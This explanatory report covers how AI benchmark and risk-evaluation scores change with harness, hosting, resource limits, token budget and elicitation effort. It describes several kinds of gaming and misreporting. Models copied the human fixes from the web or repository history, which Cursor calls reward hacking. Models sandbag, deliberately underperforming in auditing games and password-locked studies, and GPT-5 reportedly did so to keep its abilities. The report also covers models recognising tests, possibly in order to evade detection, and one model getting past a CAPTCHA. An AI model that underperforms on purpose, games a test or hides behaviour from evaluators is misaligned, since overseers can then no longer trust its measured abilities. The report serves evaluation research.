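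The programming interface can also affect scores. Many companies offer an interface compatible with OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, but it may support only some of a model's features. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, in which an agent interacts with a simulated user.

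### Memory limits

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the discrepancy to how each system enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor allowances.

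The software that runs a container has two memory settings, the amount it reserves for the container and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure. Suppose that figure is 2 gigabytes and the agent normally uses 1.8, but installing a package raises its use to 2.1 for a second. The software kills the container, the run ends and the task scores zero, even if the agent was about to solve it. The company that hosts the leaderboard's containers lets them briefly exceed their allocation.

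Anthropic then tested one Claude model in one harness under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement to no limit at all.

| Limit, relative to the recommended resources | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limit to three times the recommendation prevented many crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, so preventing crashes can explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents using methods that need a lot of memory. When asked to fit a Bayesian network, for example, some models start by installing several large data-science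 packages, which under a tight limit exhausts the memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the memory reserved for a task and the limit at which the task is killed. The two should be far enough apart to absorb brief spikes but close enough that the score is the same at both settings. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until testers document and match their configurations.

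### Internet access and repository history

In 2026, Geeky Gadgets reported that Claude Opus 4.8's benchmark score fell by 14% under conditions such as limited internet access. The figure comes from an experiment at the coding-tool company Cursor. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of bugs from real projects. That is a drop of 14.1 percentage points, or about 16% of the original score. Besides limiting internet access, Cursor had removed the project's history, which in some cases contained the human fix.

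Cursor built an AI auditor to read 731 of Opus 4.8's runs. In 57% of them, the model had found the accepted fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it had extracted the fix from the project's history. In 63% of the successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks, the model used a retrieved fix, yet its score fell by only 14 points when restrictions prevented retrieval. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks in that 55% on its own, assuming the restrictions did not affect its results on the other tasks.

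Restricting access affected some models much more than others. These are the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, each at the model's highest listed effort setting.

| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
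| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 is ahead of GPT-5.5 with open access but behind it with restricted access. Restricting access also shrinks Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from almost 15 points to 6. Cursor maintains a private benchmark, which gives it a commercial reason to cast doubt on public ones, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, 20.7 points. The gaps also depend on the prompt, because telling a model to keep working without stopping increased its attempts to find the answer.

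Other models also look up answers. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) discarded their first runs on SWE-bench Verified because DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access had fetched the original fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

### Context compaction

A long task can exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. With *compaction*, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary before the window is full. A good summary keeps the goal, the findings so far, the approaches that failed and the next step. Without compaction, the run may end when the window fills.

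GPT-5.5's better results with compaction, mentioned earlier, came from OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. An attack takes many steps, and the model may find a password early on that it needs much later.

Compaction seems to matter less on shorter tasks. One of Liu and Han's harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, does not compact. When it ran Qwen3.8-27B on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 11 attempts overflowed the context window, compared with at most one in the two harnesses that compact. But those two harnesses also failed most of the same tasks, so the overflow prevented few successes. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded one compaction in 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks run with Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness. It reduced 1,450 messages (about 834,000 tokens) to three (about 7,800 tokens) and kept the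 measured results, the rejected alternatives and the point at which to resume.

### The harness change on CORE-Bench

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run from Princeton University, tests many models in shared harnesses so that it can compare models and harnesses separately. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, requires an agent to reproduce results from published scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on this benchmark in HAL's own harness, CORE-Agent. The same model scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, according to the HAL team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

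Manual checking then raised the second score to 95%, because the automatic grader had rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences and unexpected but valid methods. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a manually checked score only for the Claude Code run, so the fair comparison is between 42% and 78%. Each figure comes from one run on 45 tasks. The unpaired standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so a 36-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The better run was also cheaper, at $87 instead of $169. The page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that the model scored only 33% in HAL's general-purpose harness.

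| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 beats its successor in CORE-Agent but loses to it by a wide margin in Claude Code. The HAL team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The team had assumed that one harness would suit most models well enough to compare them, but now doubts this.

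*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites HAL results on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified in which one model's score changed by nearly 48 points between harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified itself, Epoch AI reports smaller differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Do rankings change, or only levels?

If a better harness raised every model's score by the same amount, the choice of harness would not affect rankings. To separate this shared effect from the rest, let the score of model *m* in harness *h* be

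*S*_mh = *μ* + *a*_m + *b*_h + *c*_mh,

where *μ* is the overall average, *a*_m is how far the model is above or below it, *b*_h is the harness's shared effect and *c*_mh is the extra effect of that particular pairing. When two models run in the same harness, the difference between their scores is

*S*_1h − *S*_2h = (*a*_1 − *a*_2) + (*c*_1h − *c*_2h).

The shared effect *b*_h cancels out, so a harness can change a ranking only if its pairing effects differ by more than the gap between the models.

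When models differ greatly in ability, the choice of model usually affects scores more than the choice of harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a common harness and in its developer's own, with three trials per setting. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they estimated that model effects spanned 45 points and harness effects 9. But the models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which widens the span of model effects. Averaging over 54 benchmarks also hides model-harness pairings that do unusually well or badly on a single benchmark.

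Two narrower studies found little effect on rankings. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of long AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 kept the same order in all three harness settings. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), changing the harness raised the scores of eight models by an average of 1.2 points. The only shift that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests was Grok 4.5's gain of 7.5 points, which moved it above GLM-5.2.

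*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, with one run per combination. The gap between a model's best and worst harnesses was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six harnesses and second in the other, and either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B always came last. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. For example, Kimi K3 came joint third in OpenCode but ninth in Claude Code, where it scored about 7 points less than its own average and the harness's average would predict. Stronger models generally varied less between harnesses, which fits Epoch AI's view that the harness matters most for weaker models.

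The same harness can still affect leading models very differently. Li and colleagues ran five models in the same four harnesses on three benchmarks and obtained these scores on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
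| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Each score comes from one run per task, and the unpaired standard error of each lead is about 9 points. Claude's lead in OpenHands could therefore be chance, but GPT's lead in PI almost certainly is not. The gap between the models changes by 38 points between the two harnesses, about three times the standard error of that change, which is good evidence that the harness affects the gap.

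The transcripts suggest how a harness can produce such differences. PI sets no default time limit on commands. In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 ran a program in a way that left the program waiting forever for input. In PI, the model received no further output, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline. Kimi K3 made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but that harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then diagnosed the problem and finished the task. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which probably helps explain why it did well there.

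A harness can also change what a model will do. On another task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. In PI and the DeepSeek Harness, the run ended there and scored zero. openJiuwen automatically prompted the model to continue, and after the second prompt the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and completed the task. In a risk evaluation, the two zero scores would understate what the model can do, although its developer may want it to hand CAPTCHAs back to the user.

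Models did not always score highest with their own developer's harness. Claude Opus 5 scored highest with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra did not score highest with Codex on any of them.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated every task four times and still found extreme differences between harnesses for the same model. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, MiniMax M3 averaged 87.0% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, the highest of four models, and 12.7% in Pi CLI, the lowest. On a set of skill-based tasks, it scored only 36.4 in Codex CLI because most attempts did not end properly with a result the grader could use. The attempts that did averaged about 95. A reader who saw only the 36.4 would mistake a harness problem for a lack of ability.

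### How much is only rerun noise

Most of these experiments ran each combination once, so some of the differences they attribute to the harness are due to chance. Liu and Han measured how much by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and then repeating runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

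Four of the models attempted a larger set of 445 tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between pairs of harnesses, the 90% confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The four models ranked in the same order in all three harnesses. In one round of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both rounds, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

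Some pairings of model and harness did show a real effect. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way, of which 33 failed. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, with an interval from 7 to 23.

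These differences are mostly smaller than the ones Epoch AI reported on the same benchmark. Newer models may cope better with unfamiliar tools, and the differences may also be smaller because all three of Liu and Han's harnesses are mature products. How a harness is connected to a benchmark can also affect scores more than the harness's design. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

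*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether the effect of a harness depends on the model, using GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. In the main analysis, moving from the first harness to the third multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 for the baseline model and by about 0.4 for Claude Haiku. These effects differ significantly (p < 0.001), so a single correction for the harness would be wrong for at least one of the models.

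There is less evidence on risk evaluations. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed conduct rules for banks, using five harnesses and 156 cases for each pairing of model and harness. Averaged over the models, compliance differed by only 4.8 points between harnesses. However, one Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules itself (82.1%). The overall test of whether the harness's effect depended on the model fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Anyone using such an evaluation to decide whether a model is safe to deploy would have to run it in the harness that the deployed system will use.

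### The causes in order of size

The largest effects come from unusual pairings or outright faults, and the experiments used different models and benchmarks, so the order below is approximate.

| What changed | Largest effect | Smaller effects |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 74 points (MiniMax M3, LOCA-Bench) | Under 5 points for most pairings on SWE-bench Verified |
| Hosting company | About 40 points (GLM-4.6, GPQA Diamond) | Smaller for established models |
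| Programming interface | 23 points (MiniMax, tau-bench) | Up to 3% (OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified) |
| Internet access and project history | 21 points (Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro) | Under 1 point (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Prompt | 5–10% (GLM-5.2, mathematics) | Up to 6 points, not significant (gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond) |
| Memory and processor limits | 6 points (Claude, Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 1.5 points (SWE-bench) |

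A written protocol can remove most of the effect of memory limits by fixing both the amount of memory reserved and the limit at which a run is killed. To stop the model from looking up answers, it can require testers to block internet access and delete the project's later history, unless the task involves searching the web. In that case, testers can only read the transcripts and report how often the model looked up the answer. To limit the effect of hosting faults, a protocol can specify the host and interface, and require testers to rerun failed requests and check that the host applies their chosen settings. It cannot control a host's traffic or undisclosed changes to its service, so testers should also report the dates of their runs and the number of errors.

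Prompts and harnesses are harder to standardise. If every tester uses the same ones, the difference between testers disappears, but the effect of pairing a particular model with a particular prompt or harness remains. A protocol can only make testers disclose that effect, by requiring results from two or three harnesses, each with at least one rerun.

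## Experiments that change the budget and the elicitation effort

Changing the harness can raise or lower a model's score, but cutting the inference budget or spending less time looking for good prompts usually lowers it. In a risk evaluation, a low score may support a decision to release a model with lighter safeguards, so under-elicitation is the more dangerous error.

### Who gains from a low score

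The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two ways developers can use low scores in release decisions. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older model the developer has already judged safe, the developer can treat the new model's risk as acceptable without running harder tests. Alternatively, experts name a skill that most would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique, and the developer tests whether the model can supply it. Both arguments look stronger than they are if the new model is poorly elicited. Poor elicitation of the older model makes the comparison more cautious, because the new model then looks relatively more capable.

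A developer has opposite incentives for the coding and weapons results in a system card. A high coding score helps sell the model, while a high score on a weapons test may delay its release, require expensive safeguards or restrict sales. Readers of a risk evaluation should therefore worry that the developer used too little budget or elicitation effort, rather than too much, as they might suspect with a coding benchmark.

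This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that any developer has held back. A team could follow the incentive without being dishonest, by no longer improving its prompts once the result is reassuring. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) raises the possibility that a company could deliberately hide its model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions. Developers also have reasons to avoid underestimates, such as the lawsuits and lost reputation that would follow if a released model caused serious harm. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the company treated that model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, which a simple account of its incentives would not predict. The Forum recommends some separation between the teams that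 develop a model and those that assess it.

### Larger token budgets in cybersecurity tests

Much of the evidence on budgets comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular ran some of their private hacking tasks with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar.

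In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones in the same type of harness, so the ability to use a long run seems to depend on the model. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small for precise success rates. A run under the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a lone criminal could afford one.

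OpenAI cites another UK AISI experiment, in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. The test was a cyber range, which AISI scores by the average number of steps a model completes out of 32. The 59% is best read as a relative increase in completed steps for the model that gained the most. For example, a model that averaged 10 steps with the smaller budget would average about 16 with the larger one. The figure does not mean that the rate of completed attacks rose by 59 percentage points, because a model could complete many more steps and still never finish an attack.

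Scores on the range were still rising at 100 million tokens, so they are lower bounds. A run that had completed 16 steps when its budget ran out would keep those steps with more tokens and might complete others, but the data don't show where the gains would stop.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) extended the work to other subjects. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on the software benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult mathematical and academic questions, results improved by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens.

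AISI attributes the pattern to the length of the tasks. For 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, it compared the tokens used in the cheapest successful run with the time a skilled person would need, and found that

tokens ∝ (human time)^*α*, with *α* between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot. A fixed budget is therefore most likely to be too small for the longest tasks. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

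The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. For the best models on AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, the estimated horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every four months under the small budget, a 60% steeper trend would mean it doubled every two and a half months.

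UK AISI chose the 2.5-million-token cap knowing that it understated what models could do. Without a cap, models solved too many of the tasks for the institute to calculate a horizon, and using the same cap for every model kept their results comparable. The 14-hour estimate probably depends more on the fitted curve than the 2-hour estimate does, because few tasks in the test are long enough that the best models fail them at the larger budget.

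Unequal time limits can also skew comparisons between agents and people. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent on PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, but had four times as long. Giving agents less time was reasonable in April 2025, when they stopped improving after a few hours, but newer agents might use the extra time well.

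### When a larger budget does not help

On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model in AISI's experiments stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and a model gets no such feedback when it writes medical advice.

More reasoning can lower a score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. With only 60 problems, a small fall could be due to chance, but a model that keeps reasoning can also abandon a correct answer. This differs from the cyber range, where later mistakes do not cancel completed steps. For tests where accuracy can fall, the highest score across budgets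 is a better guide to ability than the score at the largest budget.

A flat curve of score against token budget can reflect how a model was trained rather than the limit of its ability. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes models trained under a fixed token limit by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. One Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token limit scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the untrained version when both had 4,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens, it scored 30.2 points lower. The trained model wrote about 5,000 tokens on average, while the untrained one wrote about 27,000. All 18 training runs, across three model families, showed the same reversal. A tester who saw only the trained model's flat curve might conclude that more reasoning would not help, when training had taught the model to stop early.

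### Repeated attempts and the cost of one success

An attacker can often try more than once. If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability *p* = 10%, its chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 95% in 29, by the pass@*k* formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If each attempt costs *c* = $10, the expected cost of one success is *c*/*p* = $100.

The budget for each attempt affects both *c* and *p*. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the success rate rises by the same amount with each doubling between those budgets, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The table assumes that each attempt uses its whole budget and that attempts are independent.

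| Tokens per attempt | Success per attempt | Expected tokens per success | Chance of a success from 50 million tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million | 72% (25 attempts) |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million | 62% (5 attempts) |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million | 30% (1 attempt) |

On these assumptions, the setting with the lowest success rate is the most useful to an attacker. Reporting only the 5% figure would make the model look harmless, and reporting only the 30% figure would overstate the cost of an attack.

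The assumption of independence often fails, however. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and no number of 2-million-token attempts would solve those. More generally, an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose a model's average is 10%. Ten attempts will solve about 65% of the tasks if it has a 10% chance on every task, about 45% if it has a 20% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, and only 10% if it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. Applying the formula to an average therefore gives the highest possible result.

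Testers can avoid this problem by running the attempts. AISI's main statistic in pre-release tests is pass@*k* measured this way. Irregular also calculates cost per success from actual runs, dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In AISI's and Irregular's data, cost per success first fell as the budget grew, because very short runs hardly ever succeeded. It later rose because the extra tokens went mostly to runs that had already gone wrong.

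Attempts in the real world can affect one another. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed, or teach the attacker something, which makes it more likely to. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. That is easy for an attack on software, which either works or doesn't, but much harder for chemistry instructions.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares one long run with many separate runs, using four agent systems, four benchmarks and budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Making ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points, because the best solution is then ten times as likely to come from the larger set as from the smaller one. Longer single runs produced better solutions throughout the range, but after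 a certain point each tenfold increase in length added fewer points than the last. Once a tenfold increase adds fewer than 400 points, a tester or attacker does better by starting new runs. A tester who spends the whole budget on one long run may therefore under-elicit a model, even with 100 million tokens.

### Refusals and versions without safeguards

When a model refuses some tasks, its score can be consistent with a wide range of ability. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 dangerous tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30%, but its success rate on the tasks it attempted is 50%. Its true ability could be anywhere from 30%, if it could have done none of the refused tasks, to 70%, if it could have done all of them. It may not have solved half of the refused tasks too, because models tend to refuse the most dangerous tasks, which may be harder or easier than the rest. OpenAI asks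 evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected, which lets a reader work out this range.

A refusal is also weak evidence about what an attacker could get from the model. According to OpenAI's system card, UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop the attack described earlier on GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version.

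One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to testing a version of its model that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and the best harness available. The framework still treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because harnesses and methods keep improving after the test.

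Removing refusals may not remove every effect of safety training. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that training against open refusals could leave a model that attempts a dangerous task but does it badly without saying so. In a transcript, this would look like a lack of ability.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Testers normally cannot tell how much of a model's ability they have failed to elicit, because they do not know its true level. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by training *password-locked* models, which answer well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They took the score with the password as the model's true level and measured how much of that score each elicitation method recovered without the password.

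Further training on good answers worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the true level, however many examples the researchers used. They note that this weakens one of Anthropic's early risk evaluations, which trained Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude model. This limitation would also be a serious problem for testers trying to elicit an ability that no human expert has, since nobody could write the examples.

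Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to recognise correct answers. It often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. It did not work well for mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that was too poor at the subject.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether evaluators could detect hidden ability without knowing in advance which models had it. A red team prepared five models. Two *sandbagged*, meaning that they deliberately underperformed on some tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits intended to arouse suspicion. A blue team put in 160 hours of work, using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity. It correctly identified one sandbagger but missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Prompts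 were a poor guide because some raised the harmless models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'.

In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on one correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, though the researchers established this for one model only after the game. Training on examples from other tests was much less reliable.

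Training can also add ability, which makes a higher score harder to interpret. One sandbagging model improved by 13 percentage points when given its password but by about 35 points after training on a single example. Some harmless models gained 10 points. The extra gain matters if attackers will be able to train the model themselves, for example because the developer publishes its weights. If they can only use a chat product, a score after training may overstate the risk.

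A newer study, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), found that further training recovers much less from some models. It compared several methods on models instructed to underperform and on locked models from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). Some of the locked models used passwords, and others used a different training method called circuit breaking. The scores for further training are averages over five runs.

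| Model and how its ability was hidden | Five worked examples in the prompt | Further training of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, instructions to underperform | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Mistral-24B, instructions to underperform | 15.6% | 68.1% |
| Mistral (instruct version), password | 51.4% | 17.8% |
| Mistral (base version), circuit breaking | 26.8% | 58.4% |

Neither method was best in every case, and relying on the wrong one would have left most of the ability hidden in three of the four cases. Further training also gave inconsistent results, with a reported spread of 19 points between runs for Qwen3-32B. Niyigaba and colleagues did better on most of the models by training only a few internal components, chosen because their activity changed when the model underperformed.

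These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because the locking methods differed and the newer study used multiple-choice tests with few examples, a combination that had also worked badly for Greenblatt and colleagues. But they show that one round of further training does not guarantee full elicitation. Hidden ability could be easier to find in a model that nobody locked on purpose, because the model might reveal its plan in its reasoning, or harder, because it might resist the training.

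### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5 before its release. In one test, the model learned that a high score could get its abilities removed or its deployment blocked, which gave it a reason to score below 50%. It scored 99.6%, and it scored 100% on both versions of a second test. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of this kind. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 had sandbagged to keep its abilities.

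Apollo also checked GPT-5.5's written reasoning for signs of *evaluation awareness*, meaning recognition that its behaviour was being tested. It found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples where the model had a reason to underperform, and in none where it had no such reason. In some samples, the model identified the exercise as a test for sandbagging or deception.

The near-perfect scores are good evidence that the model has the tested ability, because it could not have answered so many questions correctly otherwise. They are weaker evidence that it would show its full ability in other tests. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have performed well because it recognised that Apollo was looking for sandbagging. An ordinary test of hacking or biology would not contain the same clues. The model also scored well on the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness,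 which is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Both problems have also occurred in other models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists evidence of sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed in any model, in Meta's Muse Spark. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR concludes that evaluators cannot settle this with ordinary pre-release tests and need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

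### What a tester can conclude when more effort might help

If a risk evaluation already puts a model above the threshold for stronger safeguards, further elicitation will not change the decision. If the score is below the threshold but still rising with more budget or elicitation effort, the tester can report the score and the test conditions but cannot conclude that the model lacks the ability.

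A curve of score against resources used is more useful here than a single score. METR (2026) treats ability as this relation, with resources measured in money, time or tokens, so a reader can look up the result for an attacker with a given budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. This would help to identify runs that stopped too soon. But because models can learn to stop early, as some Qwen models did, testers also need to vary the prompt, the harness or the training before they treat a flat curve as the limit of a model's ability.

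Evaluators can test their elicitation procedure as well as the model. In its 2024 guidelines, METR suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model, whose true capability is known. It also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that they have added a large enough safety margin for future improvements. A second team can then check the declaration by trying to beat the score, and if it succeeds easily, the declaration was wrong.

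Testers can use the curve to set the margin. In AISI's example, the success rate is 30% at 50 million tokens and rises 5.4 points with each doubling. If that trend continued, an attacker who could spend ten times as much per attempt would reach about 48%. Suppose the threshold for stronger safeguards is 40%. The curve might flatten before reaching it, but the tester has no evidence that it will, so the developer should either pay for the longer runs or apply the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold.

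## Cases in which one model received two different scores

Two published scores for the same model can differ because the tests used different model versions, software, questions or rules for counting a success. The five cases in this section cover all four causes.

Each of these cases became known because outsiders noticed a discrepancy or a tester announced a change, and matching scores rarely attract attention. The cases therefore show how gaps arise but not how often. Epoch AI's comparison of eight models on GPQA Diamond is a better guide to frequency because it included models whether or not anyone had disputed their scores.

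### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them private, which Epoch AI created and administers. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released, had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch AI tested the public version and published a score of around 10% on 18 April 2025, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI’s o3* (2025).

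The 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's is too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI's score covered 180 problems and Epoch AI's covered 290, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points if each party ran the problems once. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, and pointed out that the two sets of problems differed.

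The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark, had tested o3 before its release. According to BusinessGhana, the foundation said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said on a livestream that the company had optimised the production version more for speed and real-world use, so benchmark results might differ. Both therefore agreed that the two scores came from different versions of o3.

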